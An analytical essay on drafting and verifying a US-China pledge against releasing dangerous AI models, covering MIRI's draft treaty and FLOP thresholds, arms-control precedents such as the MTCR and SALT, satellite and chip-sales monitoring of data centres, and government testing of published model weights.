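One detailed draft agreement on AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. MIRI wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, because it believes that such a system would probably cause human extinction if built with anything like present methods. The draft is stricter than a release pledge because it limits training, but writing it raised many of the same problems of wording. Under the draft, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), each state promises not to carry out forbidden training and not to permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to do so, which means a government that signed could not excuse a breach by blaming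 a private company.

The term "jurisdiction" is still ambiguous when a company has its headquarters in one country, trains its model in another and uploads it to a server in a third. A company can avoid a pledge that covers only a state's territory by moving the upload abroad, or one that covers only a state's own companies by using a foreign subsidiary. The pledge should therefore make each state responsible for everything done on its territory and for the actions, anywhere, of companies based there or controlled from there. Two states may then be responsible for the same release, which is awkward but better than neither being responsible.

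The pledge needs a separate rule for theft. A government does not break its word just because criminals or foreign spies steal a company's weights, but without such a rule, claiming theft would become the standard excuse for a deliberate leak. Outsiders can rarely prove that a theft was staged, but they can more easily check whether the state reported it on time and whether the developer had met an agreed security standard. If the pledge requires both, a state that does not report a theft is in breach even if the theft was real. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 could carry these reports once it works.

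The starting date matters because nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they counted 50 to 100 models above their proposed training limit, and many of these would already have open weights by the time any agreement began. Their draft would let people keep using these models, but any further training would count as "post-training", which has a tighter limit. A release pledge could likewise exempt models released before it starts and treat a heavily retrained one as new.

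The pledge should apply from signature if possible, because a start date announced long in advance would encourage developers to publish models while they still could. The parties could also attach a list of exempt models with a digital fingerprint of each, so that nobody could pass off a new model as an old one. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

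### Three ways to define "dangerous"

Drafters could define dangerous models by their purpose, their measured capability or their training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train them.

| Line drawn by | What would settle a dispute | How the line ages |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Orders, messages or testimony about what the owner intended | It never goes out of date, but it stays open to argument |
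| Measured capability | Results of agreed tests on the model | The definition lasts, but developers learn the tests, and better tools make old models more capable |
| Training compute | Training records, or an estimate from the model's size and data | Each gain in efficiency puts more capable models below the line |

Defining a breach by purpose, as the Biological Weapons Convention does, works worst for a pledge about release, because a developer that publishes a model for the whole world has no single purpose to examine. It works better for pledges about use, such as the pledge not to attack critical infrastructure with AI, which MIRI proposes as a starting point for the two countries.

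MIRI's draft also removes the need to prove a developer's purpose. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which nobody could safely test. The draft therefore provides that anyone who trains beyond its limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be aiming at superintelligence, so an inspector has to prove only that the training was too large.

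A capability line comes closest to what governments fear. Scher and colleagues would have preferred one, but nobody can confidently predict before training what an AI will be able to do, and by the time anyone finds out, it may be too late to contain it. This objection is strong for a pledge against building models but much weaker for a pledge against releasing them, because the developer can test the finished model before publishing it. The model could still escape or be stolen in the meantime, but that would not breach a pledge against publishing it.

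The United States already uses a capability threshold domestically. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the executive order of June 2026 set up a classified benchmark of cyber abilities to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Officials keep the benchmark secret because publishing the threshold could reveal what the United States knows about attack and defence. Secrecy may work for a domestic review, but China could not pledge to stay below a threshold it is not allowed to see.

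### What a missile limit can teach

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) has used the same capability threshold since 1987. Its members show the greatest restraint in exporting complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Half a tonne was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 kilometres was thought enough to matter in a small theatre of war. An official can classify a missile without knowing what the buyer wants it for. Systems that fly just as far with a lighter load fall into a lower category, where members have more flexibility, according to the MTCR's website.

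The two numbers would be easy to evade without the annex's definitions. The annex defines "range" as the greatest distance the design allows, with full tanks, on the best trajectory and with no wind. For a drone, this is the one-way distance. Operational restrictions do not count, so a manufacturer cannot stay below the limit by promising to fill the tank halfway. Governments must also consider whether a buyer could trade payload against range. A rocket sold as carrying 300 kilograms over 400 kilometres might be able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.

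A capability clause for AI should measure the most a model can do. If a model refuses to write attack software, anyone who holds its weights can remove that restriction. Testers should therefore remove the safeguards and give the model good tools. Each test also needs a stated running time, because a model that fails a task in one minute may succeed if given a day.

The comparison is imperfect because hacking ability has no standard unit like the kilogram. A missile's range also stays much the same after the sale unless somebody rebuilds the missile, whereas an unchanged AI model can achieve more when someone writes better software around it.

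Even a clear numerical limit does not bind a government that can decide for itself what the limit applies to. Since 2017 the United States has asked its MTCR partners to relax the rules for some drones, partly because American manufacturers face growing competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). In September 2025 the Trump administration instead reinterpreted the rules itself. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* reports its announcement that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. The limit of 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres remained in the annex but no longer blocked the sales. A state under an AI pledge might similarly relabel a powerful model as a "cyber-defence tool" unless the text ruled this out.

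### The compute limits in MIRI's draft

Compute is the easiest of the three lines to state as a number. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic. MIRI's draft of November 2025 sets three limits:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros).
- Nobody may add more than 10²³ FLOP of post-training to a model that existed before the agreement.
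- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP must declare the training first, get approval from American and Chinese inspectors and accept monitoring.

Training below 10²² FLOP would be free of oversight. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeated the same limits in May 2026.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI researchers write that nobody knows how much compute it takes to create superintelligence. They compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. They also think that current models may already be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own. They would therefore ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit far below the compute used for the leading models of 2025 and slightly below that used for some strong open-weight models,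 such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They estimate that a training run at the limit would cost about a million dollars.

The draft sets the lower limit high enough to keep hobbyists from crossing it by accident. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A set of sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. The draft would allow clusters up to that size to stay outside monitored facilities, on the theory that two years of secret training would be impractical and might attract notice.

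Other proposals set different thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 review of such plans, describes one by Bilge that would reserve training above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP until adequate safety measures exist. Bilge's outright ban begins at 25 times MIRI's figure. Miotti and Wasil would reserve training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a multinational consortium. These differences reflect how much risk each author will accept, since none has a measurement showing where the danger starts.

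If two states disagreed about whether a model was over a compute limit, they could start with a common rule of thumb. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a fragment of text), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and its developer reported 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone who downloads the weights can check the number of parameters, but an investigator would need training records or chip logs to confirm the developer's figure for the training data.

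The definition also has to prevent developers from understating how much computation they used. Chips can calculate faster with less precise numbers, so MIRI's draft counts either the raw number of operations or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. As worded, its limits apply to each training run, so a final text should add up successive runs on the same model. A small model trained on a large model's answers can also gain some of the large model's ability without the large model's operations being added to its count.

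Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent for numerical limits. It capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the cap, based on seismic estimates that could be wrong by about a factor of two. The treaty did not take effect until 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better ways to measure explosions. An AI pledge should therefore specify the limit, the method of measurement and the margin of error the parties will tolerate.

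### How a compute limit ages

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If training a model with a given capability takes C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, it will take C₀ / rᵗ FLOP after t years. A dangerous capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP now would take about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years if efficiency improved threefold each year, or about 4.6 × 10²² if it improved sixfold.

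The table shows what this means for someone with sixteen H100s, at the speed MIRI assumes. The last row uses the highest published estimate of the yearly gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Training time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 20 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²² | 5 weeks |
| Sixtyfold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | Under an hour |

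Under MIRI's limits, a model with this capability would be forbidden at first. Its training compute would fall below the 10²⁴ threshold for the ban after about two years and one month at the threefold rate, or about fifteen months at the sixfold rate. It would then need only approval and monitoring. At the sixtyfold rate, it would also become exempt from monitoring within two years.

Nobody knows which rate to use. The threefold estimate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and others, and many later authors rely on it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from threefold to sixtyfold, and warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that the pace could quicken if AI systems take over AI research.

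Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to a new network design, the transformer, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes bring larger gains in larger training runs. If this is right, a rate measured on the biggest models overstates the progress of small ones, and a low limit would become outdated more slowly than the table suggests. However, the 88 per cent figure is partly an extrapolation, so basing a treaty on it would be risky.

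To stop compute limits from becoming outdated as training becomes more efficient, MIRI would restrict research into more efficient training and allow only listed methods in monitored runs. A release pledge would not restrict research, so its compute limit would become outdated as quickly as training methods improve. The limit is therefore better used to decide which models must be tested before publication. If it is somewhat out of date, some dangerous models will escape the compulsory test, but publishing them can still break the pledge if they fail the same test afterwards.

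### Lewis's objection

James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks all this is premature. In his view, an agreement on AI and biological weapons could be either a general political commitment or a set of performance thresholds like those of the MTCR. He considers a commitment unlikely for now because the leaders it would need are busy with other things. He thinks thresholds are out of reach because people do not yet understand AI well enough to set durable ones. He would rather amend existing treaties, such as the Biological Weapons Convention.

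Much of the evidence supports Lewis. MIRI admits that its main number is a gamble, the thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of 25, and estimates of yearly progress differ by a factor of 20. But a threshold does not have to last if the parties have agreed on how to change it. Even in the MTCR, Lewis's own example, members keep revising the annex without changing its two famous numbers. The March 2024 edition changed only one entry, on a type of high-strength steel, whereas an AI agreement will need larger and more frequent changes.

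In MIRI's draft, an international technical body would be responsible for revising the compute limits. It would test models trained in the monitored range, between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, to measure how much capability developers can now get from a given amount of compute. If delay would be dangerous, the body's director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's first members would be the United States and China, each with a veto.

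That veto is the weak point, because a compute limit loosens by itself as efficiency improves, and a state that wants a looser limit only has to refuse every change. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's plan, would let a council of fifteen states decide by majority if it could not reach consensus within 24 hours. This would keep the limits up to date, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on this. They might accept a limit that falls by a fixed factor every year unless both agree otherwise. Either could then veto a change to the yearly reduction, so a state that wanted a looser limit would have to persuade the other.

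Countries could also use revisions to the limits to bargain for an advantage. Lewis recalls that in past talks on conventional arms, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. A high compute limit would mainly restrict the companies with the most chips, which are mostly American, while a ban on open weights would restrict Chinese developers more.

A joint technical body also could not do much until each government had experts whose findings it would act on. Asia Society finds that the American officials who know most about testing models, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no power over releases. The White House removed the centre's new head in April 2026 after four days in the job. China had no clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of advanced models.

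Lewis is right that no number chosen today will last. But his conclusion is too strong for a narrow pledge on release, because a bad threshold can be corrected before the next model comes out. It is a stronger objection to an agreement like MIRI's, where a limit set too high might permit something irreversible and one set too low would stop a lot of useful work.

### The weak sentence, redrafted

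The sentence "Neither party will allow the release of dangerous AI models" could become the following clause. All the figures are illustrative.

> 1. From 1 July 2027, neither party will publish the weights of a covered model. Each party will prevent anyone on its territory, and any company based there or controlled from there, from publishing them anywhere in the world.
> 2. A covered model is any model, under whatever name, that completes at least half the tasks in Annex A, averaged over ten attempts at each. Testers will remove its safeguards and use the tools and running time set out in the annex. They may also give it up to 10²² FLOP of further training.
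> 3. If a model's training has used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, including the training of any model from which it derives, nobody may publish its weights until 30 days after the other party has received its Annex A results. Publication without this notice is a breach, whatever the model can do.
> 4. A party that learns that a covered model's weights have been stolen will inform the other within 72 hours. Failure to do so is a breach.
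> 5. Models listed in Annex B by digital fingerprint are exempt, as are versions of them made with no more than 10²² FLOP of further training.
> 6. The FLOP figure in paragraph 3 falls to a third of its value each year unless both parties agree otherwise. A joint technical body will review Annex A every six months and propose changes to both parties.

The allowance of 10²² FLOP in paragraph 2 represents the amount of computation an outsider could do cheaply. If 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars, 10²² FLOP costs about ten thousand dollars.

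Suppose a company controlled from one of the two countries uploads a new model to a server in Singapore without notice. If training the model took more compute than the limit in paragraph 3, the upload is a breach, and nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. If the company understated its compute to avoid giving notice, the other government can download the weights and run the Annex A tests, and a high enough score is a breach under paragraph 1. If the company had instead given notice and reported a score of 40 per cent, and the other government measured 60, the two sides would still disagree, but both could repeat the test.

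Paragraph 4 is harder to enforce, because a government can lie about when it learned of a theft. The clause also doesn't cover internal use or copies passed on in private, which would need their own clauses. Somebody still has to write Annex A. Its tasks must be specific enough for both countries to run the same test, so each government would have to tell the other a good deal about the attacks it fears most.

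## Watching from outside with satellites and intelligence

A government can begin checking a rival's pledge with satellite pictures, trade records, intercepted messages and informants. States used these methods long before they had arms treaties to check, and considered it spying when other states used them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to accept some of these methods as legitimate ways to check each other's promises.

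### The bargain of 1972

On 26 May 1972 President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements that concluded SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend only two areas against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. The Interim Agreement put a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a US State Department account, "intensive research" had gone into ways of checking the agreements without access to the other side's territory.

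Both agreements contain the same three rules, which form Article V in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Interim Agreement* (1972). Each party would use its own "national technical means of verification" to check compliance, would not interfere with the other's means, and would not deliberately conceal things in order to impede them. The rule on concealment did not require either party to change its existing practices for building and overhauling weapons. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so, but putting up a new roof to block the view would be a breach. The American delegation put on record that it cared a great deal about applying the article to submarines in port.

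Neither agreement mentions satellites, and the US government did not publicly admit to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until 1978. But the rule against interference still protected the satellites, because a state that blinded or shot one down would have violated the agreements.

The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. The Interim Agreement banned new missile silos rather than limiting missiles, because a silo is a large, fixed concrete shaft that takes many months to build. The two sides agreed that rebuilding a silo could not enlarge its dimensions by more than 10 to 15 per cent, so analysts knew what size of change to look for. The agreement could also limit the number of submarines, because they spend years in shipyards and regularly return to port. It allowed the United States up to 44 modern missile submarines with 710 launchers, and the Soviet Union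 up to 62 with 950.

### What the satellites could not count

A photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. This mattered a lot in the early 1970s because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation recounts, the United States was concentrating on MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that can hit separate targets. The Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, so either country could add thousands of them without building new launchers. It also did not limit spare missiles in storage or mobile land-based launchers. The United States had wanted to ban mobile launchers but dropped the demand to get an agreement, and only declared that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

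The next round of talks, SALT II, began that November. One American aim was to restrain improvements in weapons as well as limit their number, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2021). A once top-secret American paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) shows that, three years later, negotiators had still not agreed on how to verify MIRVs.

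The 1979 treaty avoided the problem with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every launcher of that type counted as carrying them. Satellites and listening posts could observe flight tests, so nobody had to look inside a particular missile. The rule also counted some launchers that held single-warhead missiles, but both governments accepted this because it gave them a number they could check. The US Senate never approved the treaty, for reasons unrelated to the rule.

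AI chips sit indoors, so they are as hard to count from above as warheads. A pledge between the United States and China could copy the counting rule by treating every data centre above an agreed power capacity as able to train a forbidden model, unless its owner proved otherwise. It could also copy the ban on deliberate concealment but should drop the exception for existing practices, because AI companies routinely hide their building plans from competitors and the exception would let them continue.

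### An early map of ten methods

The first broad attempt to carry these ideas over to AI came from Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They looked for ways to detect two kinds of breach, unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, and found ten:

- **Without the other state's consent:** satellite and aerial sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
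- **With access to its sites:** inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- **Through the chips themselves:** tracking where chips are, and chips that automatically report forbidden use.

They classify the whole first group as national technical means, even though it includes informants, who are not a technical method. For each method they also name a way to evade it, such as using shell companies to avoid financial intelligence or older chips to avoid customs checks. They hope that several imperfect methods will cover each other's gaps. They leave to later researchers the two subjects that matter most for a pledge about release, which are how to detect the forbidden deployment of a model and how to check that developers have run required safety tests.

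Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the list with seven later proposals and found mostly slight variants of the same approaches. The new methods relevant to hidden sites include signals intelligence, sensors for underground construction and tracking where AI researchers work. The bigger change is that people have now tried some of the methods on real data centres, which gives some evidence of how reliable those methods are.

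### Buildings, cooling and heat

Anyone can now buy satellite images of a kind that only the superpowers had in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for at a resolution of 50 centimetres or better, usually a very large flat-roofed hall, an electrical substation, rows of backup generators and banks of cooling fans. The cooling equipment is particularly useful because almost all the electricity the chips use becomes heat that the building has to shed.

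The research group Epoch AI uses this equipment to estimate how much power a site can draw. Its *Methodology* explains that it finds candidate sites through news, satellite images and its own earlier research, then models them using imagery, permits and company disclosures. TechSpot reports that the power estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. For Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, the method gave 200 to 500 megawatts (MW), and the published figure was 300 MW.

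Imagery works better as a check on what an owner has claimed. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. A satellite picture taken eighteen days earlier shows that it had not finished laying the foundations. The company was probably just advertising, but the same comparison would expose a state that declared a false date or size. The best time to look is before the roof goes on, when the floor layout may show how many rows of equipment the hall will hold.

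Finding a site that nobody has mentioned is much harder. The Federation's report warns that even a very large data centre may look too generic to identify without a prior lead. Even after finding one, analysts probably can't tell from the picture whether it does AI work or ordinary computing, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

Commercial satellite pictures cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and a government can publish them without revealing secrets. Spy satellites take better pictures, but publishing them shows the other side how good the satellites are. When President Trump tweeted a classified photograph of an Iranian launch site in August 2019, amateur satellite watchers soon worked out which satellite had taken it.

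Heat can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50 MW building on the Vineland data centre campus with a reported start date of October 2025. In March 2026 all its rooftop cooling was in place, but SynMax's thermal review found that the building was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so the example also promotes its product. Heat sensors on commercial satellites are still less sharp than ordinary cameras. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 metres across, which is unusually good for a thermal satellite.

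Satellites can detect a data center's warm roof, but not what the chips inside are computing. A determined cheat could also hide the building underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pump its heat into a large body of water. But intelligence agencies already have instruments for detecting underground construction.

### Power supply

A data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much electricity as a small city. Scher and colleagues point out that the power lines and substations needed to supply it are easy to see from space. Some developers generate their own power, and the equipment for that is visible too. In Memphis, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35 by April 2025. After residents complained, the company began to remove the extra turbines.

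Here outsiders detected a breach of a numerical limit from the air, much as SALT's drafters had hoped satellites would. But they had a public permit to compare with the photographs, and nobody stopped the aircraft. A foreign government could not count on either advantage. The power equipment also doesn't have to be next to the chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that xAI put turbines for its next site, Colossus 2, across the state border in Mississippi.

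Analysts who use power consumption to identify data centres typically err by confusing them with cryptocurrency mines and some factories, which also draw a high, steady load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency sites, the biggest of which could use up to 500 MW. Wasil and colleagues think it should be possible to estimate roughly how many calculations a site has done from its energy use, though perhaps only accurately enough to catch large breaches.

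Utility records are more precise than satellite images. Scher and colleagues consider them less sensitive than most intelligence and therefore easier to share with an international body. That holds if the state being checked hands them over, but a rival that has to steal them from the grid operator will be as reluctant to reveal how it got them as it would be with any other stolen secret.

### Chip sales and public records

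Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so observers can start counting chips at those companies. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China without naming the owners.

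Scher and colleagues argue that sales records offer some protection even against secret government projects, since a classified programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. The argument is weaker for a country that makes its own chips or uses old ones. Sales records are also better for finding out who owns the chips than where they are. The loss of secrecy falls mainly on the companies, which would rather not reveal their customers. A government can share their records without exposing any agent or satellite.

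Public records are cheaper still, but incomplete. The United States has no official list of planned data centres, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, and developers use holding companies to hide their involvement for as long as they can, as Meta did with Wildcat LLC. But companies sometimes volunteer useful totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* draws on a disclosure by OpenAI that its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A photograph of a single site could not have confirmed that total, because OpenAI rents its computers from several other companies.

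*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests asking firms that supply specialised parts other than chips for information, and inspecting suspect sites to follow up clues from public sources. Public sources will tend to reveal more about the country that publishes more. China could learn a good deal about American data centres from planning permits and local newspapers, but the United States could not expect to learn as much about Chinese ones.

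### Informants and intercepted messages

Most of the outside world learned about Biopreparat from a defector, and an AI project would also depend on people who might disclose it. Wasil and colleagues recommend giving whistleblowers legal protection, secure ways to report and cash rewards. Their model is the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. This would work less well for a state project, because its staff may have no safe way to contact anyone abroad.

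*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI makes technical spying cheap and floods the world with false information. The reasoning is sensible, although a CIA journal might be expected to favor this view. Forged documents and faked pictures will make it harder to trust evidence that comes without a person to question. But informants may exaggerate to earn a reward, misunderstand work they saw only part of, or pass on a story that their government wanted them to tell.

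Intercepted messages can show what a project is for, which photographs cannot. But they are easy to misread out of context, and a careful organisation will keep its secrets off any network a rival can reach.

A government that uses either kind of intelligence in public risks losing the source. Publishing an intercept reveals which channel the other side should close, and publishing a detail that only a few people knew may identify the informant. A government may therefore be certain of a breach but unable to prove it to anyone else.

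### How small a site can hide

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection changes with the size of a site. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the amount of computing that one Nvidia H100 chip provides.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What gives it away if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
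| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive: it fits in a 12-metre container |

The largest of these would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so an array of towers on a small building stands out. A facility a tenth of the size would have no towers, which removes most of this clue.

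The evidence for the 10 MW threshold comes from one small experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence to base a treaty on, and intelligence agencies may well do better than one researcher with public images.

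False alarms could be as troublesome as misses. If a program searched a million commercial buildings and wrongly flagged one in a hundred, analysts would have 10,000 innocent buildings to rule out. They could compare the list with power records and chip purchases, but each false match would still take time to check. A government that repeatedly made false accusations about buildings such as hospitals would soon lose credibility.

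All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out with full confidence, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That sets a rough upper limit on the size of the biggest secret cluster, but a loose one, because many of those chips probably belong to small, innocent owners.

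Epoch AI located sites holding just 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. TechSpot appears to have reversed the figure, giving 15 per cent as the share still hidden.

No known study has tested how likely a search is to find a secret data centre of a given size. *Additional research for Plan A*, a companion to a scenario in which governments slow AI development by agreement, describes its model of covert projects as a "current best guess" and calls for more research. Nobody knows how many secret sites have gone unnoticed, so a better estimate would probably need a trial in which one team hides a site and another searches for it.

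### The power needed for a large training run

The size of site that a cheat needs depends on the amount of training and the time available. The number of chips is the total computation divided by what one chip does in that time:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (FLOP per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. A 90-day training run that uses 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 3,200 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they draw 4.5 megawatts.

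| Training compute | Chips and power for 90 days | Chips and power for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 chips, 0.45 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 790 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 7,900 chips, 11 MW |

If 10 MW is about the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect, they would probably miss the 10²⁵ FLOP run but have a fair chance of finding the site of a 90-day run at 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer trying to evade detection could spread the larger run over a year, which would reduce the power it needs to near 10 MW.

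Epoch AI's *Data Centers* tracks the largest known AI sites, counting neighbouring buildings as one site if they share an owner or operator. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 MW. The 10²⁵ run would need about 0.5 per cent of that power, and the 10²⁶ run about 5 per cent. A company with a site this big could fit either run in among its ordinary work without visibly changing the building, so it has no need for a secret site.

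Power is also becoming a weaker clue as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site provides 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or about 1.2 kilowatts each. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or about 0.44 kilowatts each. At that rate, the computers for the 90-day run at 10²⁶ FLOP would draw about 14 MW before cooling. More efficient training methods would shrink the site further.

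### Capacity is not ability or intent

A government can learn from satellites and sales records that a rival is able to train or run large models, but these sources rarely show how capable a particular model is. Two developers can use the same number of chips for the same time and get very different results, and the same site can be used to train a model one month and to answer customers' questions the next. It may even be unclear who is using the chips. Epoch AI knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but it labels its belief that Google DeepMind uses them "speculative".

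Running a finished model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with two trillion parameters needs about 25 H100s just to hold its two terabytes of weights, so four ordinary servers with eight chips each could run one copy. They would draw about 45 kilowatts and fit in a room. Nothing in the table of site sizes suggests that an outside observer would notice internal use on this scale, though serving millions of users would take much more equipment.

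The draft clause requiring notice before publishing a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP has the same difficulty. A developer could cross that threshold in 90 days with 320 chips drawing less than half a megawatt. The other government would be very unlikely to learn from outside that notice was due, and would have to infer this from the model after publication.

Satellites are even less able to detect a decision to release a model, since uploading the weights needs no new building or extra power. Only an informant or an intercepted message is likely to reveal such a decision in advance. A government warned this way could ask the other side about it in private, but would have to avoid revealing how it knew.

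## Testing a model whose weights have been published

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a rival government can download the model and test its abilities instead of guessing at them from power lines and chip sales. In The Wire China, the AI governance researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue that open-weight models are therefore a practical place for the United States and China to start cooperating on AI rules. Researchers in any country can check a published model against a standard without trusting its developer or asking for access.

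Loke and Casper also see a shared political interest, since both governments want open models to thrive and both would face a public backlash if somebody used one to cause a disaster. They propose starting with a working group of technical experts, which could move on to shared standards for high-risk open models and perhaps later to limits that cover closed models too. They warn that either country might be tempted to use safety standards to harm the other's companies.

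Once a model's weights are published, American and Chinese testers can each examine an exact copy of it, which inspectors could never do with a warhead.

### From download to verdict

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has already carried out most of the steps that a pledge would require. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is one of the fullest accounts of its methods, and covers a model that the Chinese developer Z.ai published on 16 June 2026.

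CAISI downloaded the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's online service, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model partway through. Under a pledge, the testers would also record a digital fingerprint of the files so that the other government could confirm it was testing the same ones. Developers often publish several versions of a model, each with its own fingerprint. CAISI chose a compressed version, which stores each number in eight bits instead of sixteen, because Z.ai seemed to use that version for its own customers.

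A badly configured model scores too low, so CAISI checked its set-up by repeating two tests for which Z.ai had published results. Its scores matched Z.ai's.

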